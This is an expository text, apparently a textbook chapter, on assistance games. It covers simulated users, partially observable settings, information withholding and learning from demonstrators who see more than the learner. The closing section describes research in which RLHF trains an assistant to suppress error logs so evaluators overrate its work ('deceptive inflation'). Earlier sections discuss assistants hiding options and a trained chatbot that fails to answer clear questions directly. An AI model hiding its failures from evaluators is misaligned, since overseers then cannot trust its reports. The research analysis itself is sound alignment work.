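A designer without recordings of people can train a simulated human along with the assistant. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, did this with two networks in ten-step games on a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. As in *Training an Interactive Helper*, only the simulated human, here called the principal, knows which kind to collect. The shared reward is 1 for collecting a right object and −1 for collecting a wrong one. Both networks learn from this reward, but neither sees it during play.

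The principal and assistant together averaged a reward of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the target. When each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, the pair earned 3.6 and the lone principal 1.2, and nearly all of the pair's reward came from the assistant.

The networks also learned to ask something like questions. In one version they could see only neighbouring squares, and the assistant already knew the target in half of the games, so the principal had little reason to volunteer it. An assistant that didn't know the target moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then took a step towards the object if they should collect it, and otherwise stayed put. Nobody had programmed this exchange, which was useful because the answer was worth more than the steps needed to get it.

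The drawback is that two networks can settle on a private code, like the reversed code in the paperclips example. In some experiments, both networks always made the same first move, but its direction varied between training runs. Ten people playing the principal scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the trained principal scored 4.6 with the same assistants. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. When Woodward and colleagues left those games out, people and assistants did as well together as the trained pairs, so the gap came from games in which the assistant misjudged what the person wanted.

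Woodward and colleagues suggest training with a population of partners, so that no single code always works. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for someone with limited movement. The simulated people differed in where they itched and how much they moved, and the robot was trained to predict a person's next movement from the interaction so far. It can keep learning this way with a new user because it needs to see only her movements, not the reward.

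The method did better than its rivals with kinds of people it hadn't met in training, but much worse than it did with familiar kinds. In a simpler task, where the robot moved a person to a hidden target, it earned 0.72 of the best possible reward with familiar people and 0.38 with unfamiliar ones. All of these people were simulated. According to He and colleagues, the method's main limitation is the lack of realistic simulated people.

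### Language models and hidden goals

Laidlaw and colleagues outline a similar method for chatbots. The actions are messages, θ is a description of a task, one language model simulates the user, and another judges at the end whether the conversation accomplished the task. The researchers hope this would encourage clarifying questions and discourage deception, though the claim about deception needs separate examination.

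Wu, Galley and colleagues had already built a system with much of this structure in *CollabLLM* (2025). A language model plays a user who wants a particular article, piece of code or answer to a maths problem, and the assistant sees only the user's messages. To score a possible reply, the program simulates how the conversation might continue, usually for two more turns, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

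In one case, the user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. A judge that scores single replies prefers this to a reply that asks what the user needs. When the score includes the next two turns, the question scores higher because the user's answer leads to the right program. The earlier calculation about raters who judge one reply at a time showed the same pattern.

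The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the most interactive of the trained versions. All three talked to simulated users.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

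Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% on these tasks. That percentage is relative to the second column, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. They also ran a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants. The trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

The reward combines a part for success at the task, a deduction for long conversations, and a bonus of up to 1 when a language model judges the conversation engaging. The deduction resembles the 0.1 for asking in the drinks example and belongs in a shared reward if users dislike reading. The bonus is the important difference from an assistance game, because it doesn't depend on the goal. If asking about the drink earned a bonus of 0.2, asking first would be worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the assistant would ask even when it was certain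 that the human wanted tea.

The trained model asked for clarification too often in one test, which used questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%. The bonus may be part of the reason, though Wu and colleagues didn't test its effect separately.

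### Which simulated user?

In CollabLLM, the simulated user is a general language model told to play a role. Such models tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulated user was a role-playing model. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Each simulated user had an intent that was hidden from the assistant but visible to the judge.

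In one study, 283 participants saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the assistant they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-player.

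Tests with the role-player alone would have hidden this difference. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with realistic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| realistic user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The first assistant seemed to have improved by 20 points when tested with the partner it had trained with. A developer can detect this problem before recruiting any people by testing an assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. Using a larger model for the role-player didn't significantly help, whereas using a larger model for the realistic user produced a better assistant. This agrees with the Minecraft results, where human models that learned from recordings also produced the best assistants.

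This result is harder to reconcile with CollabLLM, whose users were more satisfied even though it had trained with a role-player. The two results don't contradict each other, because the original models and the rewards differed, and CollabLLM was rewarded directly for engagement. But they don't show how much of CollabLLM's gain came from learning to infer what users want.

Suh and colleagues also depart from the assistance-game model in how they define the goal. A language model reads a finished conversation between a real person and a chatbot and summarises what the person wanted. The summary may include wishes the person formed only after seeing the chatbot's replies, but the simulated user has them from the first message. The judges then use this summary to score the conversation's quality, whereas the score in the building game is based on the number of correct blocks.

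Neither language-model project trains a separate output to predict the goal. A developer can compare AssistanceZero's predictions with the true house, block by block, to see whether a poor action came from a wrong belief or from bad planning. A developer of these chatbots sees only their replies, and a needless question could have either cause.

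## When the human sees parts of the world the assistant cannot

In the building game, both players saw every block, and the blueprint was the only thing hidden from the assistant. At home, people also know things their assistants can't see, such as whether a guest is coming or the coffee tin is empty. An assistant that watches someone make tea then has to work out both what she wants and what she saw.

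### The partially observable assistance game

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a model in which either player may see only part of the world. They define a partially observable assistance game, or POAG, as the list

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩.

The superscript A stands for the assistant. Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ are the sets of observations that the human and the assistant can receive, and the observation rule O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions. The other symbols mean what they did before. Each player sees the state and the other player's action only as far as these observations reveal them. Each player's policy depends on that player's own observations and actions, and only the human knows θ.

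In the kitchen, the state now includes whether the coffee tin is full or empty. The human observes the inside of the tin and everything the assistant observes. The assistant observes the drink the human makes, but not the inside of the tin. Emmons and colleagues say that the assistant has no private information when the human's observation always determines the assistant's, as it does here.

The parameter θ and the state of the tin are both things that only the human sees, but the assistant can learn about them in different ways. In the CIRL definition of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the transition function T doesn't depend on θ, so the assistant can learn what she wants only from what she does. The tin also affects what happens in the world. If the assistant reaches into it with a spoon and the spoon comes up clean, the assistant learns that the tin is empty without any help from her.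 With w for a hidden fact that doesn't change, Bayes' rule becomes

new belief in (θ, w) ∝ old belief in (θ, w) × P(aᴴ | s, θ, w) × P(what the assistant sees next | s, w, aᴴ, aᴬ).

In the CIRL game, the last factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels.

### Tea for want of coffee

Suppose the human is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and the coffee tin is empty with probability 0.2, whichever she prefers. Only she can see into it, and she never makes a mistake. As before, the drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other −1, but going without a drink is now worth −2. So if she prefers coffee but finds the tin empty, she makes tea.

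The assistant sees her make tea. There were four possibilities to begin with:

| She prefers | Tin | Before | Probability that she makes tea | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | full | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| tea | empty | 0.1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| coffee | full | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | empty | 0.1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The assistant's belief that she prefers tea rises from 0.5 to 5/6, and its belief that the tin is empty rises from 0.2 to 1/3. An assistant that assumed the tin was full would be certain that she prefers tea.

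The difference matters once someone refills the tin. If the assistant believes with probability 5/6 that she prefers tea, serving tea is worth 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67 and asking which drink she prefers is worth 0.9, so it should ask. The assistant that assumed the tin was full expects tea to be worth 1, so it serves tea without asking and gets 0.67 on average.

Watching her for longer may not help. If a full tin never runs out and nobody refills an empty one, she makes tea every morning under all three remaining possibilities, so the assistant's belief that she prefers tea stays at 5/6. If the state of the tin is instead drawn at random each day, independently of other days, a coffee drinker makes tea on two mornings in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the belief after the second morning is 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96.

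Real tins are somewhere in between. Suppose an empty tin is still empty the next morning with probability 0.6, and the tin is empty on a fifth of mornings overall. The table gives the assistant's belief that she prefers tea, assuming she makes tea every morning.

| Mornings of tea | Tin never changes | Empty tin stays empty with probability 0.6 | New draw each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
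| 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

Serving without asking is better once the belief exceeds 0.95. If the assistant assumes that whether a tin is empty is redrawn independently each day, when empty tins actually stay empty for a while, it stops asking after two mornings instead of four. After two mornings its belief should be only 0.89, so if the tin is full again, serving tea is worth 0.79, while asking would have been worth 0.9. The assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it counted two reaches for a tin as independent when the second only repeats the first.

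While the tin stays empty, the assistant loses nothing by confusing the two explanations, because tea is the best drink available whichever she prefers. The repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* avoids the problem in a similar way. Its hidden state can include facts as well as preferences, but the assistant only has to learn which response to each of the human's actions earns the most reward, not why she chose the action. The confusion causes a loss when the assistant applies a conclusion about her preferences to a situation where the facts are different.

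### Her behaviour as a sensor

The same dependence can help the assistant learn from her actions about parts of the world that it can't see. Suppose it already knows that she prefers coffee. If she makes tea, it can infer that the coffee tin is empty.

Suppose the tin stays as it is unless someone buys coffee, she makes her own drink again tomorrow, and a trip to the shop reduces the reward by 0.5. An assistant that doesn't watch her should stay at home, which gives an average reward tomorrow of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Always going to the shop would give 0.5. An assistant that watches her can go to the shop if she makes tea and stay at home otherwise, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same average it would get with a camera inside the tin.

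When the assistant is also unsure of her preference, it has to track the joint probabilities of her preference and the state of the coffee tin. After seeing her make tea, it gives a probability of 1/6 to her preferring coffee and 1/3 to the tin being empty. If it stored only these two numbers and treated them as independent, it would give a probability of 1/18 to her preferring coffee and having none. The correct probability is 1/6, because a coffee drinker would have made tea only if the tin was empty. Buying coffee adds 2 to the reward in that case and nothing otherwise, so the average gain is 0.33, but the assistant would calculate 0.11 if it assumed independence. If the trip reduces the reward by 0.2 and the assistant can't ask her, it should go to the shop, but it would stay at home if it used the lower figure.

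Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, call this kind of inference signalling. Players who have agreed on their strategies can infer what their teammates have seen from how they act, and this can be vital for coordination. The paper studies games between opposing teams, where an adversary can draw the same conclusions. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to signal facts as well as preferences. If she knows that the assistant can't see into the coffee tin, she might turn it upside down on the counter. This earns no reward by itself, but the assistant can infer that the tin is empty, so it should buy coffee and not treat her drinking tea as evidence of what she likes.

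### What the imagined coordinator has to track

In the earlier reduction to a one-player problem, the imagined coordinator could see everything except θ, so it gave the human a rule that assigned an action to each value of θ. How much the reduction still simplifies the problem depends on what the human sees besides θ.

Suppose first that she knows from the start whether the tin is empty and that this never changes. The designer can then add this fact to the hidden parameter, making it a pair such as "prefers coffee, tin empty". In the original drinks example, this doubles the number of hidden states from 8 to 16. The theorem on the reduction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that T doesn't depend on the hidden parameter, but the argument behind it still works when T does. The coordinator uses what happens in the world, as well as her actions, to update its belief, and otherwise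 proceeds as before.

If the tin empties and fills over time, the human's private history grows. After ten mornings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of when it was full. But she doesn't need the record if she can see the whole present state, because yesterday's tin affects future rewards only through today's state, and affects the assistant's actions only through things they both saw. The coordinator's rule therefore only has to specify an action for each combination of θ and the present state, and the hidden state of the coordinator's problem doesn't grow over time. However, the coordinator must now also predict how the tin may have changed overnight, as in the middle column of the table of beliefs.

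The problem gets harder if the human sees only part of the world. Suppose the tin is sealed, and she shakes it to hear whether there is coffee inside. The sound correctly indicates whether there is coffee with probability 0.9. If she hears a rattle, her probability that the tin is empty falls from 0.2 to 0.03, and if she hears nothing, it rises to 0.69. The assistant sees her shake the tin but can't hear the result. To predict what she will do, it has to consider both beliefs she might now hold, with probability 0.74 that she heard a rattle and 0.26 that she heard nothing.

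Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, study a model in which neither agent sees the full state, but one sees everything the other sees and does. They prove that the better-informed agent, here the human, needs only her belief about the state to act optimally. The other agent, the assistant, needs only a probability distribution over the beliefs she might have. In the special case where the two agents' observations together always reveal the state, the human knows the state, so the assistant needs only a belief about the state.

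The theorem can save a lot of work. After ten independent shakes of the same tin, the human may have heard any of 1,024 sequences of sounds, but her belief depends only on how many times the tin rattled, so she can have only 11 different beliefs. In less regular problems, the number of possible beliefs can still grow quickly with every step.

Xie and colleagues also extend the update of Malik and colleagues, which chose the human's action separately for each θ. The extended update chooses her action separately for each belief she might have. They tested it on standard problems with two agents and ten steps. In "tiger", for example, the agents can listen first, then must open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The table gives the best reward found when both agents know the state, when one agent sees what the other sees and does, and when neither does.

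| Problem | Both know the state | One sees what the other sees and does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 200 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| Pushing boxes | 244.8 | 228.0 | 223.7 |
| Mars rovers | 28.6 | 26.5 | 26.3 |

Letting one agent see what the other sees more than doubled the reward in the tiger problem but made little difference in the other two problems. It also made the best policies easier to compute. In tiger, the fastest version of the new algorithm took 2.3 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for a solver for the general problem. That version saves time by keeping only the last few steps of the less informed agent's history. When it kept too few steps in tiger, its lower bound on the best reward sometimes exceeded its upper bound, a contradiction that a designer can easily check for.

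The theorem requires the human to see everything that the assistant observes. Xie and colleagues note that if the assistant also makes private observations, both agents' policies again depend on their histories. Finding the best pair of policies is then NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues point out for partially observable assistance games (POAGs).

### Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

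These results describe the best pair of policies when the designer knows the whole game. In practice, developers often train a system on records of what people did, and the records may leave out what those people saw.

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it matters for inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator sees more than the learner. In one test, a demonstrator finds the way out of a small maze. A demonstrator with a full view knows which cell she is in, while the learner sees only the walls around its current cell. Six of the cells look identical to the learner, so it can't copy a demonstrator who moves differently in each.

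Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted combination of features, such as reaching the exit, taking a step or entering a trap. It learns the weights as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Find a policy that earns a high reward under these weights, uses only what the learner can see, and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Compare the features this policy collects with those the demonstrator collected, and raise the weights of the features that the demonstrator collected more of.
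4. Repeat from step 2.

The second step is the hard one because it requires solving a POMDP every time. Djeumou and colleagues instead solve a series of simpler linear problems, checking after each that the new policy is better. This finds a policy that small changes can't improve, though not always the best one.

If the demonstrator sees more than the learner, there may be no reward weights for which the two collect the same features, because even a learner that knew the true reward would make mistakes that the demonstrator avoids. The method can then change the weights to account for a difference in behavior that comes from what each of them could see.

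In the maze, a learner without memory got 57% less reward when it learned from a demonstrator with a full view than when it learned from one whose view was as limited as its own. The demonstrator with the full view averaged slightly more reward than the other, 48.2 against 47.8, so worse demonstrations don't explain the gap. A learner with a small memory got only 18% less, because remembering the cells it had passed through helped it tell where it was.

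The loss almost disappeared when Djeumou and colleagues also gave the learner a rule to stay out of the traps with probability at least 0.9. In a harder game, where the learner had to reach an exit without being seen by patrols, it failed without such a rule and learned an optimal policy with one. These improvements come from telling the learner more rather than from better inference, because the rules state part of what the demonstrator wants. The method also requires exact knowledge of how the world changes and of what the learner would see in each state, much of which an assistant in someone's home would have to learn.

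#### Copying without inferring a reward

A system that imitates people has a similar problem even if it never infers a reward. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) point out that even an imitator with a perfect model of everything it sees can do badly if the demonstrator has different sensors. The confounders in the title are hidden quantities that influence both what the demonstrator does and what happens next.

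The coffee tin is a confounder. Suppose the human prefers coffee. She makes it on the 80% of mornings when there is some and makes tea on the others, which is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average. A machine that can't see the tin copies her by choosing coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% of the time, at random. When it chooses coffee and the tin is empty, she gets no drink, which is worth −2. Its average reward is

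0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2)) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.12.

The machine makes each choice as often as she does, but on the wrong mornings. A machine that had learned her goals would always try to make coffee, which would earn 0.4, although she never follows that policy herself. An assistant that sees less than the human should therefore learn her goals from her behaviour, then find the policy that works best given what it can observe.

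Kumor and colleagues study when imitation can still work. They give a condition on the causal graph, which shows which quantities influence which, that holds exactly when the imitator can match the demonstrator's performance. The condition covers tasks with several decisions, whereas earlier work covered only one, and an efficient algorithm can check it. In the kitchen, suppose she writes "coffee" on a shopping list whenever the tin is empty, and the machine can read the list. The machine can then copy what she does for each state of the list and earn 0.6. However, the designer has to know the graph, and it won't include a hidden fact that nobody thought of.

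*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) considers both confounders that the expert can see and confounders that the expert can't. The distinction is useful for an assistant too, because only a fact the human can see, or has evidence about, can be her reason for making tea.

#### Taking one's own actions for evidence

A related error can occur when a machine trained on human behaviour begins to act. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) studies sequence models, such as language models, that choose each action by predicting what would come next in their training data. If a confounder influenced the actions in that data, the model treats its own action as evidence about the confounder. The paper calls the resulting mistakes delusions.

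Suppose a model learns from records of many households like the one in the first example, where half the people prefer tea and the tin never changes. In a new household, it predicts tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, samples from these probabilities, and gets tea. If the human had made that tea, her choice would have been evidence that she prefers tea or that the tin is empty. The model's choice is evidence of neither, because it was made without any information about the household. But the next morning the model predicts from a record that begins with tea, and in its training data everyone who made tea once made it every day. If nobody objects, it keeps making tea indefinitely, even if the human prefers coffee and the tin is full.

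The remedy is to treat the machine's own actions as *interventions*, which change the world but aren't evidence about the hidden facts that came before them. In Bayes' rule, the machine leaves out the factor for the probability of its own action and keeps the factor for what it sees afterwards. Its beliefs then stay at 0.5 for her preference and 0.2 for an empty tin when it makes tea, while finding no coffee on the spoon still shows that the tin is empty. An assistant that solves an assistance POMDP already does this, because its human model applies only to the human's actions. A model trained to predict whole records of behaviour doesn't do it automatically. According to *Shaking the foundations*, the training has to handle actions and observations differently, but the problem doesn't arise in tasks without hidden confounders, which include many practical ones.

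A chatbot trained on transcripts from a shop's help desk could mistake its own guesses for evidence. The staff could see each customer's account, but the transcripts don't include it. When an employee wrote that a parcel had left the warehouse, that was good evidence that it had. If the chatbot writes the same sentence as a guess and then predicts the rest of the conversation from it, it will go on to explain when the parcel should arrive.

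### Noticing the confusion and avoiding it

To an assistant that ignores the tin, the human may seem to like tea until someone buys coffee, and then to like coffee. An assistant that allows for mistakes would attribute the same behaviour to carelessness. But a coffee drinker who never makes a mistake, and makes tea only on the 20% of mornings when the tin is empty, chooses coffee as often as a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.69.

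We can distinguish the two explanations by the order of her choices. If she were careless, with each morning independent of the last, she would make tea on 20% of the mornings that follow a morning with tea. If she makes tea because the coffee tin is empty, and an empty tin is still empty the next morning with probability 0.6, the figure would be 60%. Runs of tea suggest that she is responding to something that persists from one morning to the next. This could be an empty tin or a temporary change of taste, and comparing the runs with the dates on which someone bought coffee would help to decide between them.

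In a test kitchen, the designer can record whether the tin is full, which the assistant can't see, and check the assistant's beliefs separately for full and empty tins. The assistant that assumes a full tin is certain that everyone who makes tea prefers it. It is right about 83% of tea makers overall, which shows that it is overconfident but not why. It is right about all the tea makers who had a full tin and half of those who had an empty one, which suggests that the overconfidence comes from assuming the tin is full.

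The most direct remedy is to include the fact in the model, and a rough guess at its probability may be enough. If the assistant assumes that the tin is empty with probability p, then after one morning its belief that she prefers tea is 1/(1 + p), which is below 0.95 for any p above about 0.053. An assistant that put the probability at 0.1 instead of the true 0.2 would be too confident that she prefers tea, but it would still ask.

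If a designer lets the assistant suppose any hidden fact, the assistant can reconcile any behaviour with any preference, much as it could with an unrestricted model of irrationality. But the assistant can often check a fact for itself. Suppose it looks into the tin after she makes tea and before anyone refills it. With probability 2/3 it finds coffee, which shows that she prefers tea. Otherwise its belief returns to 0.5 and it asks her which she prefers. Ignoring the effort of looking, this plan is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Asking her straight away is worth 0.9, so looking first is better if the effort reduces the plan's value by less than about 0.07.

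Questions need care, because her answers can depend on hidden facts just as her actions can. If the assistant asks what she would like while the coffee tin is empty, she may well say "tea" even if she prefers coffee. Hearing "tea" therefore raises the assistant's belief that she prefers tea only to 5/6 again, not to 1. The assistant should ask which she would choose if there were plenty of both.

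When she isn't there to ask, the assistant can change the situation by filling the tin, making sure she knows, and letting her make the next drink herself. Since she never errs in this example, that one drink will show which she prefers. Making tea while the tin was empty could not show this, however often she did it.

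## When each side sees something the other does not

In the coffee tin example, the human saw everything the assistant saw. Real assistants often know things their users don't, because they have read a web page, searched a long file or run a program in the background. They must then decide what to let the human see. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that shares the human's goal should sometimes keep information from her.

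### Observation interference

A thermometer is more informative than a light that comes on below freezing. Anyone who reads the thermometer can tell whether the light is on, but the light doesn't show the exact temperature. In general, one signal is at least as informative as another if a fixed rule, which may add random noise, converts the first into the second whatever the state of the world. It is strictly more informative if no such rule converts the second into the first.

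Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the human a strictly more informative signal. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as skipping a report because writing it would delay the work.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have accurate beliefs. Suppose it freezes on 20% of nights, and the assistant covers the light on half of those. If a human knows this and sees no light, she assigns frost a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11, which is correct. They prove that she can always form calibrated beliefs if she knows the policy and the game, or has a calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might follow. But a human who assumes the light is never covered is certain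 that there is no frost whenever she sees no light, and she is wrong on one such night in nine.

### Passing on what the assistant knows

In the main example, the human asks her computer for a list of the versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, that she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. Installing a version that is available and compatible gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0.

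Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. If the human sees the full list, she picks the compatible one with probability 0.25. If the assistant removes the other three, she always picks it. Every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference, and the human doesn't have to know about it, since she only has to pick something from the list.

In another example, the optimal assistant reveals its errors. The assistant installs CUDA on a machine whose log is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it would earn an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant first turns the log on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and earns an average of 0.5.

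The difference is that in the second example the assistant has no private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every such game, some optimal policy pair has no interfering actions:

1. Take any optimal pair, and replace each interfering action with the more informative alternative. The effects on the world and the reward stay the same.
2. The human can now apply the rule that turns the better signal into the worse one, and act as she did before.
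3. The new pair therefore earns as much as the old one.

The second step fails with the list of versions. The versions the assistant removes depend on something the human can't see, so she can't work out the short list from the full one.

The argument works again if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions. In practice, reading messages takes time, and people may misunderstand them. If both sides could share everything they see, the game would become a one-player problem, which is easier to solve.

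### Judging one action or the whole policy

The human learns less from a shortened list than from the full one if she knows only that the assistant removed something. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore say that the assistant interferes at the *action level* but not at the *policy level*.

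An assistant's policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, a different rule for choosing its action would have had the same effects and reward but been strictly more informative to a human who knew the rule. Every game has an optimal policy pair without this kind of interference. This theorem extends the familiar result that a single decision-maker never loses, on average, by having more information.

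The policy-level definition also counts some omissions as interference. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, it interferes under this definition, because trying the handle would have shown the human that the door is locked without changing anything else. Few people would ordinarily call that interference.

### Changing the choice to learn what she wants

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human prefers. In another example, the human picks one of two computers for a job, and later the assistant picks one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor, but the assistant knows neither preference.

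Suppose both computers in the first choice have ordinary processors of different brands. Her favourite brand earns 1, and the right type of computer in the later choice earns 10. If each preference is equally likely, the averages are as follows.

| What happens at the first choice | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the real choice and picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
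| The assistant makes one computer look like a graphics machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real choice and also tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Because the display is false, she gets a random brand, but her choice reveals which type she prefers. She could reveal the same thing without interference by using a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines. This also earns 10.5, but it requires an agreement to ignore the brands she is choosing between.

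Emmons and colleagues say that a human *acts naively* if she picks what is immediately best for her whenever her choice doesn't affect the state of the world. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels. This can be true even if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send her messages. If the two can communicate freely in both directions, neither is needed. The assistant could ask her about a single decision, but they have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

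### Sparing her a difficult choice

The last reason is that people make mistakes. A human has to choose between two options for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which option is better. After reading the summary, she values the better option at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

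If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the average rewards are:

- summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 3.93
- manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) = 3.86

When the manual shows a difference of only 1, she picks the worse option 27% of the time. With the summary, she always sees a difference of 4 and picks the worse option 1.8% of the time. The assistant should therefore show her the summary, even though neither side has private information.

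Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The result comes from assuming that people choose less carefully when they think less is at stake, and it also depends on β. The manual is better when β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.25, it yields 3.26, compared with 2.92 for the summary. Anyone using this result to justify withholding details would first need to measure how people actually make mistakes.

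### How much should the assistant hide?

To study the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest using only the attribute she can see. The assistant's best response is to hide the products with the lowest values of the attribute it sees, counting any value it can't see as 0.5.

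The experiments used 30,000 simulated games per setting and varied β from 0.01 to 100. At the two extremes, the human chooses almost at random or almost perfectly, and simple formulas give the average reward.

| Human | Products whose second attribute the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chooses at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
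| chooses perfectly | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| chooses perfectly | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| chooses perfectly | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. If she chooses perfectly, it should hide nothing when it has no private information, and hide more as its private information grows. The simulations showed the same pattern. Hiding products is still a crude way to communicate. If the assistant could tell a perfect chooser all five of its numbers, she would earn 1.48 on average, more than she would with any amount of hiding.

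### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The assistants described so far maximise the human's true reward. RLHF instead trains a model on the judgements of people who may not have seen everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this training in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that the evaluator estimates the reward by averaging over what she believes might have happened. Ordinary RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so it trains the model to maximise her estimate.

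In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another 1 because the human evaluator dislikes it. If the log mentions only the driver, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there and that it hid a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but she estimates 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure shown in the log looks worse to her, at 1 − 5 = −4.

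| Policy | True average reward | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| install the driver and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors. It would favour logging them if the evaluator gave hidden failures a probability above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its reward by more, on average, than the policy with the highest true reward would, so it looks better to her. In *overjustification*, the other failure, the assistant reduces how much she underestimates its reward but earns less true reward. A doctoral student does this by spending an hour-long meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

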